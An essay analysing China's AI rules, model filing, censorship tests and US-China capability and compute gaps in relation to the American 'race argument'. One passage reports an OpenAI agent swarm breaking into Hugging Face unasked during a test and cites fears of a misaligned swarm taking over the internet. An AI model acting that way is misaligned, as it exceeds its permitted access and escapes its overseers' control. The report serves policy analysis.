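# Does China's AI regulation slow its leading AI labs, and does the race argument hold?

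## The American race argument and China's AI rules

The race argument is that if the United States or its allies restrain AI development, China will not, so restraint would only lose them the lead. American politicians and technology executives have used it for years against proposals ranging from voluntary safety tests to a complete halt. China has had binding rules on AI since 2022, and since August 2023 companies there have had to test public chatbots and file the results with the state before launch. Whether those rules count against the race argument depends on what the argument claims and what the rules restrain.

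### The order of June 2026

On 21 May 2026 President Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Lawfare reported that it cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the executives were already flying. Trump explained that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

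The plan Trump had balked at was voluntary. In April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security holes in software, and officials wanted to see such models before they spread. Trump eventually signed an order for this on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. They don't have to, and under one clause the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models.

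It is unclear how much weaker this order was than the May draft. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes it as a slightly slimmer version of the same order, with a testing window of 30 days instead of 90. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two texts nearly identical. Either way, worry about China delayed a measure that asked companies to submit a model for voluntary inspection.

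### Four premises

Written out as steps, the argument runs:

1. Restraint slows American labs.
2. China will not restrain its own labs.
3. The American lead would therefore shrink or vanish.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the risks of moving fast.

"Lead" here means time: how many months pass before the best Chinese model matches what the best American model could do.

Whether restraint slows a lab depends on the kind of restraint. A moratorium does so by definition, but a month of voluntary testing may cause no delay if the company prepares the rest of the launch at the same time. Pacing falls between the two and means deliberately developing more capable AI more slowly than possible, without stopping. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) suspects that the United States might lose little even by pacing, because sprinting causes delays too. By October 2026,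 failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months. This evidence comes from one company during one bad period, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would have got further by being more careful. Still, it is reason enough to test the first premise case by case.

People who make the claim about China tend not to give evidence for it. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, praised Trump for revoking President Biden's executive order on AI, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". By then China had three binding AI regulations in force, one of which required companies to test their models before launch. Sacks could have made the better argument that those rules restrict what chatbots tell the public but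 not the race for capability. That argument can be settled only by reading the text of the rules.

The argument that regulation would shrink the American lead also depends on how large that lead is, which slogans leave out. A one-month delay matters more to a country that is two months ahead than to one that is two years ahead. The argument's American advocates disagree about the size of the lead.

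### The flat version

In the unqualified version of the argument, any slowdown is a loss. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China wins global dominance and the West does not. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument through years of lobbying. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 Andreessen's firm funded a campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, and the campaign told voters on its website that the bill would let China take the lead. Transformer has leanings too, since its main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, and an argument can be true even if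 it is convenient for those who make it. But the record does show that people have used this one against restraints as small as required safety tests.

Trump makes the race argument without qualification. In September 2026, two days after the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, he told reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" and insisted that the United States keep its lead over China (CNA, 2026, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*).

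In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). If that were literally true, no risk from haste could outweigh the risk of losing, and the fourth premise would hold however large the risks from haste were. Yet a week later Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with Chinese officials (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*), which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of his warning.

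Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, ruled out a moratorium on AI because "we will lose our edge to China", though he thought companies could slow themselves down if they wished. In the same remarks, reported in Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he called for independent auditors and transparency from developers. So he applies the race argument to a halt, but apparently not to every rule.

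### Amodei's conditional version

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts most of the premises but concludes that AI development should slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. And during a test that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly aligned but more capable could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the danger. In 2023 he had found a slowdown pointless, because researchers could not learn much about the risks from the weaker models of the time.

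His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier lab (a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability) with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify it.

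China's progress limits the middle step. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the passage as saying that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. If they slow by more, Chinese projects could pull ahead. In an invented example, American labs lead by six months, and Chinese labs advance as fast as American labs would at full speed. If the American labs run at 80 per cent of full speed, they make 9.6 months of progress in a year and lose 2.4 months of their lead, so the lead lasts two and a half years. At 50 per cent, it lasts one year.

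Chinese progress may also depend on American progress, which would lengthen those periods. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have stayed close partly through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lab that learns from the leader's outputs has less to learn from when the leader slows down. Anthropic does not draw that inference, but it follows from the company's account, and it weakens the argument that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down.

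Anthropic does conclude that policy can enlarge the lead. It argues that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by cracking down on distillation and tightening export controls, the US limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China or on Chinese firms' remote use of such chips. It also warns that in a close race companies would skip precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Trump's reasoning on 21 May, a week after the paper came out, fits the warning about governments fairly well. Anthropic competes commercially with the Chinese labs it wants to constrain, so its enthusiasm for these measures calls for some caution.

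In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. He still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wanted the United States to hold safety talks with China while maintaining export controls.

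Amodei agrees with Bessent on the stakes. He thinks a Chinese lead would pose grave danger, because Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies take care to prevent. If those risks did not materialize, China could use its lead to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard concedes that the United States cannot simply stop while China carries on, but he thinks Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. He asks what the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. Drones need factories, minerals and trained units as well as a capable model. He also notes that Amodei fears AI may escape human control, yet assumes when discussing China that the same AI will obey whichever state builds it. The objection does not show that a Chinese lead would be harmless, but it does show that the advocates have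 worked out only one side of the comparison in the fourth premise.

Parrack argues that if the real American advantage lies in compute, the processing power available to train and run models, then measuring the lead in months understates how much delay the country can accept.

### What China's rules require

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objects to the unqualified version of the race argument. He says China has had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations for four years, and largely caught up with the United States in that time. He argues that China has been able to regulate AI and compete at the same time, not that the regulations caused its progress. How much this weakens the race argument depends on what the regulations cover.

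The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees internet censorship, is the regulator in charge. Its first AI regulation, in force since 1 March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a news feed or online shop. It gave users the right to turn off personalised recommendations. Providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also declare their algorithms to the CAC within ten working days after launch, a process called algorithm filing.

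The deep synthesis rules took effect on 10 January 2023. They cover software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. Companies must label output that could mislead the public, verify who their users are, and have users obtain consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit. Firms that supply the underlying technology must make an algorithm filing too. The CAC issued the rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and did not write them with a general-purpose chatbot in mind.

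The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies brought the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services into force on 15 August 2023. Under Article 2, the measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, but not to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. The CAC's April 2023 draft had also covered research and development, but the final text dropped this.

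This exemption may be the part of Chinese AI law that matters most to the race argument. A lab in Hangzhou doesn't have to file anything under the Interim Measures until it gives the public access to a model. Before then, it can train the largest model its chips allow, test it, and have its own engineers use it to build the next one. The rules are therefore good evidence on whether a compulsory test before release ruins an AI industry, but not on whether Beijing would ever hold back capability itself. Like the Chinese rules, the June order that Trump hesitated over concerns the weeks before release. The Chinese rules contain no equivalent of Amodei's speed limits.

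Article 17 requires providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and make an algorithm filing. In practice, that assessment gave rise to a separate procedure called model filing, in which a company submits its service and safety tests to the CAC before public launch. The company examines its training data, tests the model and sends a report to the CAC's provincial office, along with its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and the instructions it gave its data labellers. The provincial office checks the file and tries out the model, and the national office reviews the case. A successful service gets a number and a place on a public list. A company that only builds an app on another company's filed model completes a lighter registration. Some early applicants waited several months, according to Sheehan.

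Later rules add duties without changing this structure. Since 1 September 2025, AI-generated content has had to have one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata, and platforms have to check for the metadata label. In 2026 the government added rules for companion chatbots. The CAC's December 2025 draft of these rules required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and required a human to take over when a user talked of suicide. Rules on agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, also came in 2026.

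### The test a chatbot has to pass

A national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, sets the pass marks that the Interim Measures leave out. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and replaced a technical document from February 2024. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies use it to prepare their filings. It lists 31 kinds of risk under five headings: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine.

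The checks begin with the training data. If more than 5 per cent of a sample from some source is illegal or harmful, the company may not use that source. The company then tests what it has collected, and afterwards the model:

| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | at least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | at least 98% acceptable |
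| Answers to questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse, from a bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | refuses at least 95% |
| Harmless questions, from a bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | refuses at most 5% |

A hypothetical model whose training data has passed could still fail by refusing too many harmless questions. Reviewers ask it 1,000 questions from the main bank and accept 927 of its answers (92.7 per cent), which is enough to pass. It also refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse (97 per cent), which is enough to pass that test too. Reviewers then ask it 300 harmless questions on subjects such as Chinese history, ethnic customs or the political system. The model fails because it refuses 24 of these (8 per cent), and the limit is 15 (5 per cent).

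The requirement in the last row of the table prevents a company from using the easiest way to make a chatbot politically safe, which is to have it decline anything that sounds political. The company has to loosen its filters and run the tests again, but only slightly. The model must still refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions, so it would pass with six more lapses but fail with seven. Building a model that discusses history freely while avoiding the forbidden parts takes real engineering work. Any estimate of how long that work takes has to come from the filing records.

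None of these marks depends on how capable the model is or how much compute went into it. The 31 kinds of danger don't include help with biological weapons or an AI escaping human control, the sort of risk that Amodei wants more time to address, so a lab can fully meet the Chinese standard without testing for them. According to Anthropic's paper, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

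As of December 2026 China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the plan for 2025. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI, but the article mostly states a policy of supporting research, improving ethical norms and monitoring risks more closely. Chinese officials instead take an approach they call *xiao, kuai, ling*, which Sheehan translates as "small, fast, flexible". They issue a narrow regulation for each problem, reuse tools from the previous one, and leave the details to technical standards that the companies help write.

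## What filing records and company experience show about delay

The CAC publishes a list of the generative AI services that have passed model filing, but not how long each company waited. Estimates of the delay therefore rest on approval dates, a few companies' accounts and the judgement of researchers who follow the process.

### The registry

Baidu, among the first companies to win approval, opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the general public on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed model filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) gives the regulator's figure for 2024 as 238, which leaves 64 for the last months of 2023. The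 regulator dates its total from April 2024, but then the yearly figures would not add up. The monthly average rose from about 14 in 2023 to 20 in 2024 and 37 in 2025. By the end of 2025, another 435 apps had completed the lighter registration.

Zilan Qian analysed a much larger set of more than 6,000 records, dating up to November 2025, in *China's AI Landscape*, but most were algorithm filings, which did not involve the full chatbot test. In April 2025 the same two lists held 3,739 entries, of which 3,234 were algorithm filings, according to Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. An entry can be a large general-purpose model or a tool that makes product pictures for online shops. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries, while DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the country's frontier labs, had three each, so a lab can evidently compete at the frontier with very few filings.

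Local governments also pay companies to file. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and Qian found dozens of cities offering between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing. For comparison, the Chinese lab MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 on rented computing to train its M1 model. Some companies may therefore earn more from a filing than they spend on it, so growth in the registry is poor evidence of growing innovation.

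A company that fails the procedure still cannot launch. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, compared the Chinese system with the British government's register of its own algorithms. British departments publish descriptions of their systems, and no regulator reviews the descriptions. Pi and colleagues conclude that filing in China works as approval before market entry, although it sounds like record-keeping.

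### How long a review takes

Qian says a review usually takes two to three months for a service that runs an existing model unchanged, and two to five months for a model that the applicant has trained or fine-tuned. Qian does not explain where these figures come from. Nobody could calculate them from the registry alone, because a record gives the approval date, owner, province and a short description but no submission date, according to Trivium China's list of the published fields.

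Approvals after the release of DeepSeek's R1 offer a rough check on Qian's estimate. R1 came out in January 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. Approvals of services running existing models surged about three months later, and approvals of newly developed models about six months later. A company that only wanted to put R1 into an app had little to build, so the three months probably went mostly to paperwork, testing and review, which fits the estimate. The six months are harder to interpret because they also include the time companies spent training or adapting a model before they applied.

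Outsiders could also estimate the average wait if the CAC published the number of pending applications. In a steady queue, that number equals the number of approvals per month multiplied by the wait in months. At 37 approvals a month and a wait of two to five months, about 75 to 185 applications that were eventually approved would have been pending at any time in 2025. Without the real number, the two-to-five-month wait remains an informed estimate.

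The registry also omits rejected applications and models that companies abandoned or never submitted, so the approved services may have had an easier time than the average applicant. It doesn't cover military research, internal corporate systems or services for customers abroad. An approval date doesn't show whether the company's engineers sat idle while they waited or were already training the next model.

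For frontier labs, the most important gap concerns updates. The registry lists model families, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as a single entry, "DeepSeek". Pi and colleagues describe a duty to update filed information within 10 to 20 working days, but Qian found that only a few developers had refiled for new versions, all in 2022 and 2023. This suggests that a lab goes through the full wait only once, for its first public product, although the CAC could examine an update without creating a new entry.

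How long Chinese users wait depends on whether a lab needs a review for every model or only for its first. Suppose a lab finishes a better model every four months and each review takes three. If only the first model needs a review, users get that one three months late and the rest on time. If every model needs one, they get every model three months late. Even then, the lab still finishes a new model every four months, as long as its engineers start on the next one while officials examine the last. The wait slows research only if it deprives the lab of something research needs, such as revenue or user feedback.

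### What companies have experienced

Sheehan gives the clearest account of losses. Besides the early applicants who waited several months, he describes companies that looked at the requirements, gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial applications. He doesn't name them, and nobody knows whether any would have become a serious competitor. But counts of approvals leave out these losses, which probably affected small firms without a compliance department most.

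When Zhipu, one of the stronger Chinese labs, applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the work of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a syndicated New York Times report. The rules made Zhipu responsible for keeping out information that the government considers illegal, and the company could not promise that regulators would always find it compliant. If they did not, it might face "significant legal, financial and operational consequences". Lawyers write such warnings to cover anything that might go wrong, and this one gives no figure for the cost or the delay. Zhipu earned about 84 per cent of its 2024 revenue from models installed on customers' own systems. Much of that business may fall outside the Interim Measures, which exempt uses that don't reach the public. *Move fast, but obey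 the rules* presents access to chips as the industry's main concern and regulation as a further constraint.

Some delays may have little to do with the rules. Apple needed a Chinese partner to offer AI features on iPhones in China, and chose Alibaba. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC was holding up the two companies' applications, and its sources blamed tension between Beijing and Washington. That explanation is plausible because Alibaba had more registered tools than any other company and knew how to get a product approved. The case shows that a regulator with the power to approve launches can use it for other purposes, but it is weak evidence about how long safety testing takes.

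Companies still have obligations after approval. From April to July 2025, the CAC ran an enforcement campaign against the misuse of AI. Pan and Xu quote its public account, which says that the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and the security company 360 improved its blocking of political and pornographic content. Such changes take engineers' time, but the CAC did not report that either company had to withdraw a product.

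The clearest case of officials slowing a product for safety comes from cars. Chinese carmakers had expected the government to approve certain autonomous driving systems in 2025 and had begun preparing for mass production. In March of that year, three university students died in a crash while using Xiaomi's assisted-driving mode, and regulators slowed the approvals. They did so even though China was testing and deploying driverless cars more aggressively than any other country. The case involves carmakers rather than frontier labs, and the restraint applied to deployment.

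### Censorship and capability

Content controls might also hurt Chinese labs by making their models worse, even without delaying a launch. Pan and Xu measured the most visible effect by putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, in 100 separate conversations per model, with the questions in random order. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked.

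When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of questions, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 per cent. DeepSeek also had the highest share of completely inaccurate answers, about 22 per cent, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

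Decades of censorship have removed material from Chinese training data, which could explain some of the refusals. To test that, Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. The Chinese models refused somewhat less often, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups also narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models aren't simply worse at answering questions. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was a version from before the Interim Measures took effect. Pan and Xu do not claim that the regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM originated at a university, for example, which may explain its openness equally well.

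Pan and Xu did not test general capabilities such as coding, mathematics or scientific reasoning, so we cannot tell from DeepSeek's 36 per cent refusal rate on political questions how much worse it is at writing software, if it is worse at all. A direct test would compare the same model before and after its political training on the same set of ordinary tasks. By their account, DeepSeek matched the best American models in January 2025 while refusing over a third of their questions, so heavy censorship did not keep it from the frontier. But it also refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. If a filter caused that refusal, filters may also interfere with other harmless work.

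### How the rules became lighter

The Interim Measures could have delayed the labs far more. The CAC's draft of April 2023 required developers to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, which the Carnegie Endowment, in a history of Chinese AI policy, calls an effectively impossible standard. Scholars held roundtables and published proposals for changes, and large companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final version required only effective measures to improve the data. According to The Star, the draft's requirement that all training data comply with the state's information controls would have delayed companies' training of new models by months. The draft would therefore have slowed development, whereas the present review mostly delays a launch.

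The Carnegie Endowment attributes the CAC's retreat to the shock of ChatGPT, American chip controls and a weak economy, in which growth had fallen to 3.1 per cent in 2022 and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023. The state's economic planning agency signed the final regulation directly after the CAC, a sign of the agency's new influence. Over a longer period, the Carnegie Endowment finds that Beijing loosens control when it feels technologically behind and tightens it when it feels strong. This gives some support to the race argument's premise about China. The rules were bearable partly because officials feared that strict ones would leave Chinese companies further behind, so their light burden is not evidence that Beijing would accept a much more burdensome restraint.

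Sheehan thinks the burden also fell because the regulators learned. They had only a crude understanding of the technology when they began meeting companies about their algorithms in 2022. Under the "small, fast, flexible" approach, they spent years designing tests and going through the results with companies, which taught them what to ask for. Sheehan thinks this has made enforcement much more streamlined and reasonable. The rise in monthly approvals fits his account, but more applicants or more staff could also explain it. Qian's two to five months are not obviously shorter than the early "several months", so the process may have become more predictable without becoming much faster.

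Companies continue to contest draft rules. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told the New York Times that some influential technology companies had won changes at the draft stage. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks outsiders underestimate this pushback. In *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, he recalls that Alibaba and Tencent refused to hand over customers' loan data to a national credit scoring scheme. He also translates a critique of the December 2025 draft rules on companion chatbots. In it, Chen He, a data compliance manager at a securities firm, expects AI companies to object collectively.

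One of Chen's objections is that the draft would have required companies to get separate consent to train on users' conversations. The existing security standard allows this training by default, as long as users can reach the off switch in no more than four clicks. Chen doubts that many people would agree if an app asked them outright. Ding expected officials to weaken another clause, which required training data to reflect "core socialist values", because they would find it very hard to enforce. His precedent was an early version of the security standard that required companies to keep a blacklist of data sources, a requirement that later versions dropped.

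The consent clause could affect a lab's research more than a longer review would. Good training data is already scarce, as Chen points out, and developers use feedback from conversations to improve their models. A wait for approval ends after a few months, but a company that loses access to its users' conversations has less data for training every later model.

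## What capability and computing comparisons show about the lead

By most comparisons, China's labs have been catching up since the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, though how close they are depends on the test. If the rules had seriously slowed them, they should have fallen further behind. But the rules may have had little to do with the labs' progress.

### How many months behind

The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American models have held the top score since 2023. Up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

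The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), uses a method from school examinations to estimate an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function. On CAISI's reporting scale, every 400 points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. In April 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving.

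Converting scores into months requires another choice, because two models rarely score exactly the same. Suppose American models score 148 in January and 155 in May, and a Chinese model scores 150 in September. The Chinese lag is eight months if measured from the January model and four if measured from the May model. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each side's results and compare the lines. CAISI also fits such lines.

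Two later estimates come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model by the company formerly called Zhipu, and from a comment in the forum thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), which is based on Epoch's index.

| Chinese model | Closest American match | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models, 2023 to December 2025 | Various | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
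| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | About 6 months | Epoch's index, as read in Abu Baker's thread |

DeepSeek's own results put V4 only about two months behind. CAISI is a US government body and may not be neutral, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results, and two of them used private tasks. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on a public mathematics contest, but V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even unintentionally, so CAISI's longer estimate is probably more accurate.

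The same disagreement followed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But a week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 trailed the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 exploit tasks, it never took full control of a target, while the best models did so in 20 on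 average. These tests covered only one field, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the American lead has disappeared.

### Why percentages mislead

In Stanford's annual AI Index, the gap between US and Chinese AI fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, according to Abiri (2025) in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, and stood at 2.7 per cent in the 2026 edition (Caixin Global, 2026). But Bloomberg Intelligence found an average gap of 10 to 15 per cent over roughly the same year, before it fell to 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

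Stanford's comparison uses Arena ratings, which have no natural zero, so a percentage gap depends on where the scale starts. If the leader's rating is 1,500, a gap of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and users would prefer the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time. On CAISI's scale, the same calculation puts DeepSeek V4 behind GPT-5.5 by 37 per cent. Neither percentage shows how many months of delay a government could accept.

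Measuring the lead in months also has a weakness, because it doesn't show how much models improve in a month. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November, compared with the previous record of 169 and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 162. The American lead therefore grew from 7 points to 12 in one day, but K3.1 Pro still trailed the first American model to pass its score by six months.

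### China regulated, then largely caught up

Sheehan uses the order of events to argue against the claim that any regulation at all would lose the race. When the Interim Measures took effect, he writes, China's best models were already far behind and the gap looked likely to widen. Chinese companies then began to release models that rivalled American ones, even though they faced much heavier requirements than those in either version of Trump's order.

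"Largely caught up" is a generous description of a lag of six to eight months, and Sheehan himself thinks American companies have regained some of their advantage over the past year. The larger problem is that nobody can observe how Chinese labs would have done without the CAC's rules. They might have narrowed the gap to three months. In that case the rules delayed them by several months, and the before-and-after comparison would not show it.

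China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and firms such as Alibaba have the engineers and money to build at scale. Sheehan thinks capital, talent and compute matter far more than policy. These strengths could have hidden any slowdown caused by regulation.

A defender of the race argument could add that following is easier than leading. A Chinese lab can learn from models that already exist, so it may be able to keep up under rules that would make the leader lose its place. This reply is fair if a rule interferes with research, but weaker if the rule only delays a launch, because a two-month wait delays either company by the same amount.

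China's rules mostly delay launches, and China has not tried a cap on development. Sheehan's comparison is therefore evidence against the claim that any regulation would lose a country the race, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of a cap.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, attacks the same claim more broadly. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it assumes that deregulation brings a lasting lead, that rules severely hinder innovation, and that racing ahead makes a country safer. He disputes the first assumption by pointing to how fast the gap between American and Chinese models collapsed. But American labs can lose each advantage within months and still stay ahead, because by then they have built something better. They have stayed ahead on Epoch's index since 2023. If they slowed down, they would lose some of this protection against being overtaken.

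He disputes the second assumption by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage investment. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This research makes it plausible that complying with ordinary rules rarely determines which country leads, but it cannot show the effect of a rule intended to slow development.

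### Compute and export controls

Compute more plausibly explains why the American labs stay ahead. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The gap between companies can be larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) shows that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

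Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI sites, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, estimated how much heat those units could remove, and inferred that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the three buildings in operation. They put the total at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

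Horinger's estimated capacity is 7 per cent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Even the top of the estimated range would be only about 12 per cent. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, but none that Cottier and Bye reviewed comes near Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity but lacks good chips, a shortage Cottier and Bye blame on export controls. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and they think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

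The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train its next model on Huawei chips, which delayed the release. The company returned to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run finished models. By December 2026 Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Running a model on Chinese chips has evidently become practical, but that doesn't show that a lab can train a frontier model on them.

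Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts their remote capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by March 2026, or about 690,000 H100-equivalents by Cottier and Bye's conversion, which is less than the rented capacity for 2026.

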